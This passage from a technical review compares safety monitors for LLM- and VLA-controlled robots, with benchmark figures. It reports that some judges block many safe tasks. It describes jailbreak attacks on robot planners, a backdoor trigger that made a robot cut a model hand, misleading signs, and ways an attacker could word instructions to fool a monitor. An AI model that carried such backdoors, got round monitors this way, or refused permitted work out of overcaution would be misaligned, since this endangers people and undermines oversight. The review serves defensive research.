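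To separate awareness of danger from planning skill, the researchers also measured whether each plan avoided danger, regardless of whether it would work. When an action couldn't go ahead, they changed the simulated state so that it could. Among the 18 open models, which ranged from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%. The share of plans that avoided danger varied much less, from 38% to 57%.

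The share of tasks completed safely was close to the product of these two measures. For the DeepSeek model in the table, 99.3% of plans worked and 56.9% avoided danger. The product is 56.5%, and the measured share was 56.3%. Larger open models therefore completed more tasks safely mainly because more of their plans worked, and only slightly because more of them avoided danger.

Dangers to privacy, trust or social norms were harder to avoid than physical ones. GPT-5 safely completed 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers but only 63.5% of the tasks with social dangers. In one example, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. RoboGuard's instruction to "respect privacy" requires similar social judgment, so its privacy rules may be less reliable than its collision rules.

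Adding between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to a sample of 50 tasks also reduced the share of tasks completed safely, by an average of 18.6 percentage points. GPT-5-mini still found workable plans almost every time, but its share of safe completions fell by 22.9 points. A real home contains far more irrelevant detail than a typical DESPITE task.

These results probably understate how well an LLM would write safety rules. The models in DESPITE had to complete a task and received no list of dangers, while RoboGuard's LLM has general rules to apply and no other task. The researchers also chose the 1,044 tasks because they were difficult for a group of seven models. The tests date from November 2025, so newer models may do better. An LLM drafted the hidden danger conditions. People reviewed them and rejected about a third of the tasks that had passed the automatic checks, but some conditions,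 especially the social ones, remain a matter of opinion.

If engineers know about a dangerous condition in advance, they can write a rule against it. For example, the rule that the robot must never place a knife on a table when a child is near becomes G(child_near(table) -> !place_on(knife, table)). An automaton built from this formula would catch every plan that breaks the rule, provided the robot knows where the child is.

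### Completing the safe part of a request

RoboGuard's all-or-nothing check is a disadvantage when a request is only partly harmful. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (Taheri, Taban et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a robot to put an oven mitt on the counter and leave the oven running with its door open. The paper's system, RuleGraph, drops the oven instruction but still has the robot move the mitt.

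RuleGraph uses LLMs for most of its steps:

1. One LLM turns six general principles into rules for the scene, without receiving the user's request. The rules are in plain English, such as "never touch a person if you are holding knife_1".
2. Another splits the request into parts. A judge labels each part as legitimate or not in the light of the whole request, and looks for parts that are harmless separately but dangerous together.
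3. The system combines the legitimate parts into a safe goal. If nothing legitimate remains, the robot refuses.
4. For each relevant rule, an LLM writes a separate plan that reaches the goal without breaking that rule. A simulator checks that the plan is physically possible, and the judge checks that it obeys the rule. The LLM can revise the plan several times.
5. The system merges the plans two at a time, checking each new plan against the rules of both, until one plan obeys them all.

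If the system can't find a plan that obeys the rules, it either revises the goal and starts again or gives up. With n rules, step 5 needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds of merging, so eight rules need at most three rounds.

Taheri and colleagues compared RuleGraph with RoboGuard and SafePlan, another system that screens requests and checks plans. All three used GPT-4o. The first test used RoboGuard's 70 harmful behaviours, with attack prompts from RoboPAIR. The second used 97 longer requests, most of which mixed one harmful task with legitimate ones. The researchers counted a request as handled correctly if the robot completed all the legitimate parts and none of the harmful ones, or refused when the whole request was harmful.

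| System | Attack success, 70 harmful requests | Handled correctly | Attack success, 97 longer requests | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 98.6% | 1.4% | 100% | 0% |
| RoboGuard | 5.7% | 82.9% | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| SafePlan | 2.9% | 94.3% | 5.2% | 19.6% |
| RuleGraph | 0% | 98.6% | 0% | 83.5% |

RoboGuard and SafePlan were bound to do badly on the longer requests because neither is designed to carry out part of a request, so their attack success rates are a fairer comparison. RuleGraph also stopped every attack by an attacker who could see its internal decisions, while RoboGuard let through 10% in the same test. In a separate test, RuleGraph completed all 40 harmless requests, so it does not stay safe by refusing everything.

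RoboGuard did somewhat worse than in its developers' own tests, although 5.7% of 70 requests is only four successful attacks. Taheri and colleagues traced each failure to an incorrect formula. In the oven example, the LLM wrote G(!switchoff(oven)), which forbids the robot to turn the oven off. The automaton enforced this rule and approved the dangerous plan.

In another case, the request was to take a carbon monoxide detector off its outlet and put it on a closet shelf, which would disable it. RoboGuard's LLM forbade switching the detector off but not removing it, and added a rule that the detector must end up on the shelf. In RoboGuard's original design, that LLM never receives the user's request, so it is unclear how the attacker's goal got into the rules. The version that Taheri and colleagues tested may have given the LLM more information than the original does. If so, their results may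 exaggerate RoboGuard's weaknesses.

RuleGraph lacks the formal guarantee because it uses an LLM instead of an automaton to decide whether a plan obeys the rules. Its safety seems to come mainly from splitting up the request and checking each part. When a single plan that had to obey every rule at once replaced the separate plans, only two of the 97 attacks succeeded, but the share of requests handled correctly fell from 83.5% to 67.0%. Separate plans therefore mostly help the robot finish the legitimate work.

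RuleGraph needs many more LLM calls than RoboGuard's single query. With eight relevant rules and no two plans alike, it would need 15 plans (eight at first, then four, two and one). Writing and judging each plan once would take 30 calls, not counting revisions or the calls that write the rules and split the request. That may be acceptable before a long household task, but the robot would have to repeat at least some of the work if a person walked in halfway through.

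## Can a second language model judge whether a plan is safe?

RuleGraph uses an LLM to decide whether a plan obeys written rules. An LLM can also judge a plan without such rules, relying on what it learned in training about fires, poisons and fragile objects, so nobody has to foresee each hazard and write it down.

A second language model could help catch unsafe plans in which each step looks harmless on its own. For example, throwing out a cardboard box is an ordinary chore unless the robot put someone's medicine in it a few steps earlier.

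*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) gives two reasons why such plans are hard to judge. A home contains many objects, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the steps that matter may be far apart. In the paper's example, a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it, with unrelated steps in between.

### The apple and the model hand

The same group, from Binghamton University in New York, also demonstrated a backdoor attack that is clearly visible in the plan. They gave a mobile robot a compromised LLM planner and asked it to bring an apple to a cutting board and cut it with a knife. Normally, the robot cut the apple. When the request also contained a trigger word, the robot put the apple on the board, picked up the plastic knife and cut a plastic model hand beside the apple, according to Popular Science.

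In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Rakin, one of the researchers, warns that many robotics companies don't train their own LLMs and may use a third party's model. Such a company could install a backdoor without knowing it.

An input filter has little to detect in the request, but even a simple judge should flag the plan because it contains a command to cut a hand. An attack that spreads the harm over several ordinary commands is harder to catch.

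### How PROTEA follows a plan

PROTEA needs the plan, the robot's world model and an LLM that the robot maker trusts. It works as follows:

1. It removes every object that the plan doesn't involve from the description of the surroundings.
2. An LLM judge receives the next command, the list of valid commands, the current state of the remaining objects and the commands it has already approved. It answers "malicious" or "not malicious", with a short reason if the command is malicious.
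3. If the command is malicious, PROTEA stops the plan, and the planner can try again with extra constraints.
4. Otherwise, a separate LLM call predicts how the command will change the objects and updates their recorded state.
5. PROTEA repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has checked the whole plan.

Suppose a plan for serving coffee also gets rid of someone's medicine:

| Command | State recorded afterwards | Correct judgment |
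|---|---|---|
| Put the medicine in the box | The medicine is in the box | Not malicious |
| Put the cup by the coffee maker | The medicine is still in the box | Not malicious |
| Put the box in the bin | None, because PROTEA stops | Malicious: the medicine is in the box |

The researchers compared PROTEA with two simpler methods. In the whole-plan method, the judge receives the entire plan and a full description of the surroundings, and gives a single answer. The object-filtering method is the same except that it leaves out irrelevant objects.

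### Tests on 1,438 household plans

To test the judges, Altaweel and colleagues built a dataset called HarmPlan. They took 750 plans from VirtualHome, a simulator of household activities, and wrote 91 harmful behaviours to insert into them. Fifty are explicit and take four to six commands, such as putting paper on a stove and switching the stove on. The other 41 take six to 13 commands and cause harm indirectly, for example by pouring detergent into a glass and emptying the glass into a coffee maker.

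In the easy plans, the harmful commands come one after another at the beginning or end. In the medium plans, two to four ordinary commands separate them, and in the hard plans at least five do. In a hard example on the *PROTEA* project page, the robot puts paper in a frying pan, makes toast, then puts the pan on the stove and switches the stove on.

HarmPlan contains 1,438 plans in total. The paper reports precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, instead of a false-positive rate. If D is the detection rate, P the precision, and N_h and N_s the numbers of harmful and safe plans, the false-positive rate is

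F = D × (1/P − 1) × N_h / N_s.

The estimates below assume that the 750 original plans are the safe ones, which leaves 688 harmful plans. When GPT-4o-mini judges whole plans, D = 0.940 and P = 0.902, so F is about 0.09.

| Judge | Detection rate, whole plan | Detection rate, PROTEA | Estimated false-positive rate, whole plan | Estimated false-positive rate, PROTEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 9% | 20% |
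| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 3% | 26% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 7% | 39% |

Checking each command separately therefore made these three judges worse. They detected no more attacks and raised many more false alarms, partly because every extra check is another chance for one.

The judge in PROTEA also isn't given the robot's later actions, so it flagged some commands that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a bin. It raised other false alarms by treating useless actions, such as throwing away clean towels, as malicious. Altaweel and colleagues recommend either the whole-plan method or PROTEA for models like these, but the whole-plan method did better in their results.

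PROTEA was more useful with three weaker judges. When given the whole plan, Llama 3.3 70B detected 78.7% of harmful plans, Mixtral 8x22B 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%, with estimated false-positive rates of 5% to 6%. Removing irrelevant objects raised their detection rates by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans, and PROTEA generally raised them further. The paper doesn't give these models' precision with PROTEA, so the higher detection rates may have come with many extra false alarms.

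All six judges were worst at noticing when the robot was throwing away something important, such as keys, a wallet or a phone. Most missed attacks resulted from poor reasoning about objects and consequences, not from mistakes in tracking them. In one case, the robot put a spoon in a bowl, put the bowl in the microwave and switched it on. This resembles the example of the fork in the lunch box, but here the judge had all the information it needed.

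PROTEA needed 22 to 26 LLM calls per plan on average, which took 25 seconds with GPT-4o-mini and 204 seconds with Grok-3-mini. Without object filtering, it would have processed about four to seven times as much text. A robot could do some of this checking while it moves, but a person waiting for it to bring coffee would probably notice the delay.

The study doesn't measure how many tasks a robot would still complete with PROTEA installed. Its physical demonstration shows a robot carrying out a harmful plan by throwing away a medicine container, but doesn't show how often PROTEA would stop such a plan. Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that PROTEA is "reasonably accurate". That seems fair for its detection rates with the better judges, but a robot that refused a fifth of its safe tasks would be frustrating to use. The judges are now old models, and newer ones may do better.

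### RoboSafe writes checks as code

*RoboSafe* (2025) describes a monitor that combines a model's judgment with written rules. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, writes short checks in Python, and the computer runs them before each action.

Some checks concern the current scene. The model lists the visible objects and properties such as whether they are sharp. It then retrieves the three most relevant cases from a memory of earlier decisions, using the score

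S = ω [λ cos(a, aᵢ) + (1 − λ) cos(c, cᵢ)].

Here a is an embedding of the proposed action and c an embedding of its context, meaning the scene, the instruction and the robot's recent actions. The embeddings aᵢ and cᵢ describe a stored case. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Setting λ to 0.6 makes the action count slightly more than the context. The weight ω gives more influence to whichever label, safe or risky, is rarer in the memory, so that the many safe cases don't outweigh the risky ones.

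Using these cases as examples, the model explains whether the action is dangerous and writes corresponding checks. A check might test whether the robot is holding a knife, fork or hammer. If any check detects a danger, RoboSafe blocks the action.

Other checks concern the recent past. At the start of a task, the model works out from the instruction which actions must come in a particular order. There are three kinds of requirement:

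- **Prerequisite:** the robot must take the fork out of the microwave before switching it on.
- **Obligation:** the robot must turn the stove off within a set number of steps after turning it on.
- **Adjacency:** one action must follow another immediately.

If the robot breaks a requirement, RoboSafe inserts the missing action and then lets the original plan continue. This is less disruptive than abandoning the task.

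RoboSafe also adds its own decisions to its memory if the code ran without errors. But a check can run without errors and still be based on a poor judgment, which may then influence later decisions.

### What RoboSafe's 36.8% means

The researchers tested RoboSafe in a simulator on tasks from SafeAgentBench. They used three planner designs based on GPT-4o, and the monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared RoboSafe with four other methods. ThinkSafe uses a model to judge each action, AgentSpec enforces rules written by people, Poex adds safety rules to the planner's prompt, and GuardAgent is a monitor for software agents. The table gives averages over the three planners.

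| Monitor | Dangerous tasks carried out | Safe tasks completed | Long tasks planned safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 96.2% | 10.0% |
| Poex | 74.9% | 39.1% | 9.3% |
| AgentSpec | 66.2% | 91.2% | 9.3% |
| GuardAgent | 54.2% | 53.9% | 8.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 7.6% | 24.1% | 6.0% |
| RoboSafe | 4.8% | 89.0% | 36.7% |

The paper claims that RoboSafe reduces hazardous actions by 36.8% compared with leading alternatives. That figure matches the relative difference between ThinkSafe and RoboSafe, but the rates at which they allowed dangerous tasks differ by only 2.8 percentage points. With one of the three planners, ThinkSafe allowed slightly fewer dangerous tasks than RoboSafe.

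ThinkSafe prevented the robot from completing about three-quarters of the safe tasks, while RoboSafe reduced the completion rate on them by only 7.2 percentage points. A monitor can easily achieve a low rate of dangerous actions by blocking almost everything, so that rate needs to be read together with the completion rate on safe tasks.

The long tasks test whether the robot meets requirements about order, such as turning off a stove after using it. RoboSafe more than tripled the share of safe plans, but almost two-thirds of the plans were still unsafe or failed. RoboSafe also had some help, because the researchers generated its first eight memory entries from a separate part of the same benchmark. They gave GuardAgent eight examples from that benchmark too.

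The reported average time for checking and carrying out an action rose from 0.13 to 0.15 seconds. That increase probably leaves out the time spent waiting for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is unlikely to examine an image and write code in 0.02 seconds.

The researchers also tried RoboSafe on a small robot arm in two staged situations. In one, the arm was about to swing a knife, and in the other it was about to drop a wooden cube on a person lying on the platform. RoboSafe stopped the arm both times after it had picked up the object. This shows that the system can run on a physical robot, but two trials are too few to show much about its reliability.

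### EMBGuard judges a picture and an action

General-purpose models are slow and tend to be overcautious, so Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, trained small models specifically for this job. EMBGuard receives an image I and a proposed action a written in words, and returns three answers:

(I, a) → (r, t, h)

Here r indicates whether the action is dangerous, t is one of seven types of risk, such as fire or contamination, and h is a description of the hazard.

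The training data contain 15,100 pairs of images and actions, with the images made by an image generator. Many of the pairs differ from another pair in only one important detail. For example, watering a plant is dangerous if there is a power strip below it but safe if there isn't. Moving the power strip away is safe even though the strip is in the picture. A model that learns to flag every picture containing a power strip will therefore get many of the training examples wrong.

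Choi and colleagues tested EMBGuard on 329 photographs of homes and laboratories, each paired with an action, and on 563 generated examples kept out of training. They trained the larger version of EMBGuard from Qwen3-VL 4B.

| Model | Danger judged correctly, photographs | Danger judged correctly, generated images | Hazard identified, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 47.3% | 58.3% | 10.5% |
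| EMBGuard 4B | 54.3% | 71.2% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.8% | 69.1% | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% | 61.4% | 29.3% |

The last column covers only dangerous scenes that the model had correctly flagged.

EMBGuard is competitive with the much larger commercial models, as the paper says, but none of them did much better than guessing on photographs. EMBGuard's accuracy was 54.3%. Since about half of the photographs show dangerous cases, its detection rate was only about 9 percentage points higher than its false-positive rate. People were right 85.6% of the time on a smaller sample of the same photographs.

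Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its accuracy by flagging nearly everything, including 83.3% of the safe scenes. EMBGuard raised fewer false alarms but missed more dangers. It also missed many disguised attacks in the earlier comparison of input monitors.

Choi and colleagues also tested the models on simulated household tasks, one step at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 88% of the dangerous steps, but only 22% of its alarms were correct. EMBGuard again raised fewer false alarms and detected fewer dangerous steps. The steps came from prepared sequences that a robot could follow safely, so the test doesn't measure how many tasks false alarms would keep a robot from finishing.

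EMBGuard's main advantage is speed. On one graphics card, the larger version takes 0.72 seconds per check and the smaller version takes 0.54 seconds, so a robot could check every command without long pauses.

A correct alarm can still be unhelpful if the explanation is wrong. Choi and colleagues passed the monitors' answers to other models, which chose an action to remove the danger. Their choice was suitable 90.4% of the time when the monitor had correctly identified both the type of risk and the hazard, but 28.4% of the time when it had got both wrong. EMBGuard's low score for identifying hazards is therefore a practical problem.

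EMBGuard judges one image and one action, with no record of earlier steps. If the box is closed by the time the robot carries it to the bin, EMBGuard can't detect the medicine. It also needs the action to be described in words, so it doesn't work directly with VLAs.

### Shared blind spots

Whether a judge detects a dangerous plan may depend on why the planner produced it. A planner with a backdoor may still have learned what is dangerous, so an uncompromised judge that has learned the same things could catch the plan. But if the planner produced the plan because it never learned that sealed containers can explode, a judge trained on similar data may not have learned this either. A judge that misses 10% of dangerous plans in a benchmark could therefore miss a much larger share of the planner's own mistakes.

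None of these three studies measures this effect. People designed the harmful behaviours in HarmPlan, so these behaviours don't reflect what a planner tends to overlook.

There is some indirect evidence that models share weaknesses. Every judge in HarmPlan had the most trouble with lost belongings. Choi and colleagues found that general-purpose models focused on visually obvious risks, such as fire and sharp objects, and often missed crushing, contamination and chemical exposure.

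Using a judge from a different company, as RoboSafe's tests did, might reduce the overlap. It would also help against backdoors, because otherwise one compromised supplier could provide both the planner and the judge.

### Misleading text and overcautious judges

The judge is also an LLM, so text can mislead it. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes planted signs and posters that mislead robots. Similar signs and posters could also deceive a judge that uses camera images or object labels.

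RoboSafe's monitor allowed 5.2% of dangerous tasks under role-play jailbreaks, compared with 86.9% without a monitor. RoboSafe argues that a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't affect the monitor's reasoning. However, the monitor also receives the user's instruction, and uses it to retrieve earlier cases and to write the checks on the order of actions. An attacker who knew about the monitor could therefore word the instruction to target it instead. RoboGuard avoids this risk by keeping the user's prompt away from the LLM that writes its rules.

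PROTEA's step-by-step judge is partly protected from misleading text because it receives commands in a fixed format rather than the user's words. The whole-plan version also receives a description of the task in ordinary English, which could include misleading text. Robot makers could leave this description out, but the judge might then be worse at identifying the plan's purpose.

Overcautious judging is also hard to correct because engineers have no threshold to adjust. The same was true of the LLM judges in the PRISM study, which also flagged many safe instructions. Engineers can reword the judge's prompt, but they would have to test each new wording on both safe and dangerous plans, and repeat the tests when they replace the model. Running the judge several times on each plan would also be sensible, since an LLM can answer the same question differently. Altaweel and colleagues ran each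 judge only once on each plan, so their results don't show how often a judge's answers vary.

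## Can the robot's movements show that something is going wrong?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually writes no plan that a rule checker or an LLM judge could examine before the arm starts moving. It predicts a short action chunk from new camera images, executes part of the chunk, and repeats until the task ends. A monitor therefore has to check the robot many times during a rollout, often more than once a second. It can examine each chunk, and the activations that produced it, shortly before the motors execute the chunk.

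### Four signals during motion

The first signal is disagreement between overlapping chunks of predicted actions. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested π₀, a VLA that predicts 50 actions at a time and executes the first five before predicting again. The other 45 actions cover the same moments as the first 45 of the next chunk. The two predictions usually agree when the task is going well and tend to differ when the VLA is in trouble. VLAs such as OpenVLA lack this signal because they predict one action at a time.

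The second signal is the spread among sampled actions. Many VLAs generate actions from random noise, so running one twice on the same image gives two slightly different chunks. A wide spread can mean the VLA is uncertain, but it can also mean there are two good ways to do the job, such as picking up either of two cups. Extra samples also take time. According to *SAFE*, drawing ten samples instead of one made π₀ 1.5 times slower and a related model, π₀-FAST, 2.2 times slower.

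The third signal is an unfamiliar observation, such as the green towel that Xu and colleagues gave their robot. The fourth is the VLA's features (the activations of one of its layers), which differ depending on whether the task is going well or badly.

### How SAFE turns features into a failure score

*SAFE* uses the VLA's features. It plotted the final-layer features of π₀-FAST during ten simulated tasks and found that features from failing rollouts of different tasks ended up in the same region. In one rollout, the features entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. If failures at different tasks produce similar features in the VLA, a detector trained on some tasks could work on others.

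At each step t, SAFE combines the final-layer features into a single vector eₜ and passes it to one of two small networks. The first, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), scores every moment separately and adds up the results:

sₜ = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(eₜ))

Here g is the network and σ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1. If the results for five steps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the failure score rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4, 1.3 and 2.2. The score never falls, so it slowly rises even in a successful rollout.

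The second network is an LSTM, which processes the features in order and outputs a score between 0 and 1 that can depend on earlier events, such as two missed grasps.

Both networks learn from rollouts that people have labelled as successes (y = 0) or failures (y = 1). For the MLP, training minimises

Σ [y Σₜ (t − sₜ) + (1 − y) Σₜ sₜ],

where the outer sum covers all the rollouts. This pushes the score towards its maximum, t, at every step of a failed rollout and towards zero at every step of a successful one. The networks have only one or two layers, train in under a minute and add less than a millisecond to each step. The alarm threshold changes during the rollout, and conformal prediction sets it from successful rollouts.

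### SAFE on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The researchers tested SAFE in two simulators and on a Franka robot arm. The arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, putting a lid on a pot and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. In every test, they kept some tasks out of training. The table gives AUCs for SAFE and, for comparison, for the spread among ten sampled actions.

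| VLA and setting | SAFE (MLP), tasks seen in training | SAFE (MLP), unseen tasks | SAFE (LSTM), unseen tasks | Spread of actions, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO simulator | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| π₀-FAST, LIBERO simulator | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| π₀, LIBERO simulator | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| π₀, SimplerEnv simulator | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| π₀-FAST, Franka arm | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.59 | Not tested |

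SAFE generalises fairly well in simulation but poorly on the physical arm. The researchers suggest this is because the arm's tasks were more varied, so the failures had less in common. When they plotted the arm's features, successes and failures overlapped. The single region of failure may therefore result from testing on a few similar tasks.

Disagreement between chunks worked less consistently across VLAs. STAC, which compares ten samples of each chunk with ten of the next, had the highest AUC of any method tested (0.85) on unseen tasks with π₀-FAST in LIBERO. With π₀ in the same simulator, its AUC was 0.48, no better than chance.

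To measure how early the alarms came, people watched videos of the failed rollouts and marked the moment they would have taken over. SAFE often raised an alarm before that moment. With π₀-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step.

The arm has hardly moved by then, so these alarms must be based on the scene or the instruction. SAFE may have learned that certain tasks or starting positions tend to go wrong. That would still be useful, but it is closer to estimating a task's difficulty than to detecting a mistake. This was also one of the settings in which SAFE exceeded its target for false alarms.

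### VLA-FAIL needs no failed rollouts

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs only the demonstrations used to train the VLA for its tasks and some normal rollouts to set the thresholds. It uses two scores and raises an alarm if either is too high.

One score is the Mahalanobis distance of the VLA's last-layer features from those in the training data. The VLA produces a separate set of features for each action in a chunk, so the detector calculates a separate mean and covariance for each position in the chunk, then uses the largest distance. On a physical kitchen task with X-VLA, using one mean and covariance for all positions reduced the area under the precision-recall curve (explained below) from 1.00 to 0.67.

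The random noise that VLAs start from would also change the features, even if the camera image stayed the same. The detector avoids this by using the same noise every time it calculates the distance.

The other score, action-chunk consistency, measures how far the new chunk departs from what remains of the old one. If a chunk contains H actions and the robot executes the first R, then H − R actions overlap. For one direction of movement, the score is

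cₜ = (1/vₜ) × (1/(H − R)) × Σᵢ |old position R+i − new position i|,

where i runs from 1 to H − R. The detector averages cₜ over the three directions of the gripper's movement. The value vₜ is the distance between the lowest and highest positions in the overlapping part of the new chunk, with a small minimum so that the score doesn't explode when the robot is almost still. Dividing by vₜ makes the same disagreement count for more during slow, precise movements.

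### A worked example

Suppose a gripper is moving to the right, each chunk has five positions, and the robot executes two before predicting again. The old chunk is 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 cm. After the first two positions, the remaining predicted positions are 4, 6 and 8 cm. The table shows two possible new chunks.

| | Start of new chunk | Differences from 4, 6, 8 | Average difference | vₜ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
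| Carries on | 4, 7, 9 | 0, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 5 | 0.13 |
| Turns back | 4, 2, 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

A robot may have a good reason to turn back once, for example because an object has moved. Seligmann and colleagues therefore smooth the score:

sₜ = 0.9 sₜ₋₁ + 0.1 cₜ

If the smoothed score is 0.13 and the robot turns back once, the score rises only to 0.22. If each of the next chunks also contradicts the one before it, the score reaches 0.43 after four contradictions. With a threshold of 0.4, the alarm would come only then, so smoothing delays true alarms as well as preventing some false ones.

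### How well the two scores work together

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with X-VLA and π0.5 on six physical tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies conditions such as lighting and camera position. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average share of alarms that are correct across detection rates.

They also report a timing score that combines precision with how far into a failed rollout the first alarm comes. A missed failure counts as an alarm at the end of the rollout. Lower scores are better, and they are comparable only within a column. The table gives averages for LIBERO-Plus.

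| Detector | Precision-recall area, X-VLA | Precision-recall area, π0.5 | Timing score, X-VLA | Timing score, π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk consistency alone | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Feature distance alone | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| VLA-FAIL (both) | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Spread among 32 samples | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| STAC, 32 samples | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

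STAC again did very well with one VLA and badly with another. VLA-FAIL was more dependable and needed much less computing time. It added 1 to 3 milliseconds to the time taken to produce a chunk, which is 77 milliseconds for π0.5 and 136 milliseconds for X-VLA.

The paper concludes that only VLA-FAIL, which combines consistency with feature distance, works reliably across tasks, but its results support a weaker claim. On LIBERO-Plus, consistency alone had a slightly larger area under the precision-recall curve than VLA-FAIL with both VLAs. Averaged over the six physical tasks, both methods scored about 0.94 with X-VLA, but consistency alone scored higher with π0.5 (0.83 against 0.77). The main benefit of adding feature distance was earlier alarms with X-VLA.

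The two scores detect different problems. Consistency works best when the robot makes fast, jerky movements. Feature distance is often better when the robot keeps repeating a failed action or falls back on a default movement that doesn't suit the situation.

Combining two detectors can also raise the false alarm rate. If each score exceeds its threshold in 5% of normal rollouts, up to 10% of normal rollouts will trigger at least one detector, so engineers who want 5% overall have to raise both thresholds.

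### When does a failure begin?

SAFE learns from one label for each rollout. If a robot works normally for ten seconds and then drops a cup, training treats all ten seconds as examples of failure. Ma and colleagues argue that this makes alarms come too early or too late. They built FailureSpot to learn from the moment of failure instead.

Marking that moment by hand takes a lot of work, so FailureSpot needs it for only a few rollouts:

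1. It calculates a rough failure score for every step from the disagreement between chunks and the size of the movements.
2. A small network learns to predict this rough score from the VLA's features.
3. The network picks out the rollouts about which it is most uncertain. People go through these frame by frame and mark when the robot first clearly goes off course. This covers 15% of the rollouts.
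4. The network trains again on these labels.

The researchers measured how well each detector separated failing moments from normal ones. On unseen tasks, the MLP version of FailureSpot had an AUC of 0.91 with π₀, compared with 0.77 for the MLP version of SAFE. With π₀-FAST, the AUCs were 0.86 and 0.82. With OpenVLA, FailureSpot did no better than SAFE on unseen tasks, and the best version of each had an AUC of about 0.67. At its most accurate threshold, FailureSpot's alarms came slightly before the average moment of failure, although they may have included a mixture of early and late alarms.

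These tests also show how much SAFE depends on its training tasks. Its AUC for telling failed OpenVLA rollouts from successful ones on unseen tasks was at most 0.57, compared with 0.73 in its developers' own tests. Ma and colleagues trained it on three tasks instead of seven, which may explain much of the drop.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, label the same rollouts almost the opposite way from FailureSpot. They label every step before the failure as a positive example, whereas FailureSpot treats those steps as normal, and they ignore every step after it. They reason that steps recorded after a robot has dropped a cup train the probe to recognize a past failure, while an alarm is most useful before the cup falls.

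FailureSpot's labels suit a monitor that should stop the robot when something goes wrong, while the probe's labels suit one that should prevent the mistake. However, some of the steps labeled as warnings in the probe's training data probably contain no sign of trouble.

To test their approach, Podolinsky and colleagues counted only alarms raised no later than the moment of failure, which Gemini 3.5 Flash estimated from video. The table shows the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-positive rates from 0% to 40%. A monitor that flagged rollouts at random at the start would score 20%.

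| Unseen tasks | SAFE (better version) | Podolinsky and colleagues' probe |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 39.9% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO, GR00T | 51.2% | 47.4% |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 42.3% | 40.2% |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations of familiar elements | 46.2% | 47.0% |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 30.1% | 39.0% |
| Physical arm | 25.1% | 25.8% |

The probe clearly does better when the robot needs a skill that was absent from training, which is where the paper's headline improvement of up to 30% comes from. Elsewhere the results are mixed. On the physical arm, neither method did much better than random flagging, although this test was small and noisy. Failed grasps made up 57% of the arm's failures and occurred 4.7 seconds into the rollout on average, so a monitor has only a few seconds to give a useful warning.

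### A guarantee on missed failures

Conformal prediction limits only false alarms. Podolinsky and colleagues use failed rollouts as well as successful ones to set the threshold, which allows them to limit both kinds of error. Their method, Learn-then-Test, looks for a threshold at which

P(false-positive rate ≤ α and early detection rate ≥ β) ≥ 1 − δ.

The engineers choose the targets α and β, and δ is the risk that the guarantee is wrong, here 10%. If the calibration data can't support both targets, the method returns no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated runs, depending on the targets. It is useful because the engineers learn that the monitor isn't good enough before anyone relies on it.

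When the method returned a threshold, it met both the false-positive and detection targets in every run on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee no longer applies, it met the false-positive target in 40% to 86% of these runs and the detection target in 57% to 90%. Thresholds from ordinary conformal prediction met the false-positive target on unseen tasks in at most 21% of runs.

### Changed conditions and repeated checks

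A robot in a home will often meet conditions absent from its training. Zhu, Liu and Liu (2026), in *VLA-Scope*, changed seven things in a simulator: the background, camera, wording of the instruction, lighting, image noise, layout of the objects and starting position of the robot. OpenVLA still succeeded in 751 of 1,400 attempts, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar scene would have interrupted more successes than failures. OpenVLA failed 28% of the time when the layout changed and 78% when the camera changed.

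VLA-Scope first uses the opening image and instruction to classify the change. During the rollout, a classifier similar to a linear probe combines the kind of change with statistics on the robot's movements so far and a running average of the VLA's activations. The researchers tested it on tasks it had not seen in training, with an alarm threshold of 0.5.

| Actions executed | AUC | Failures above the threshold | Successes above the threshold |
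|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 60% | 36% |
| 30 | 0.77 | 58% | 14% |
| 60 | 0.85 | 71% | 13% |

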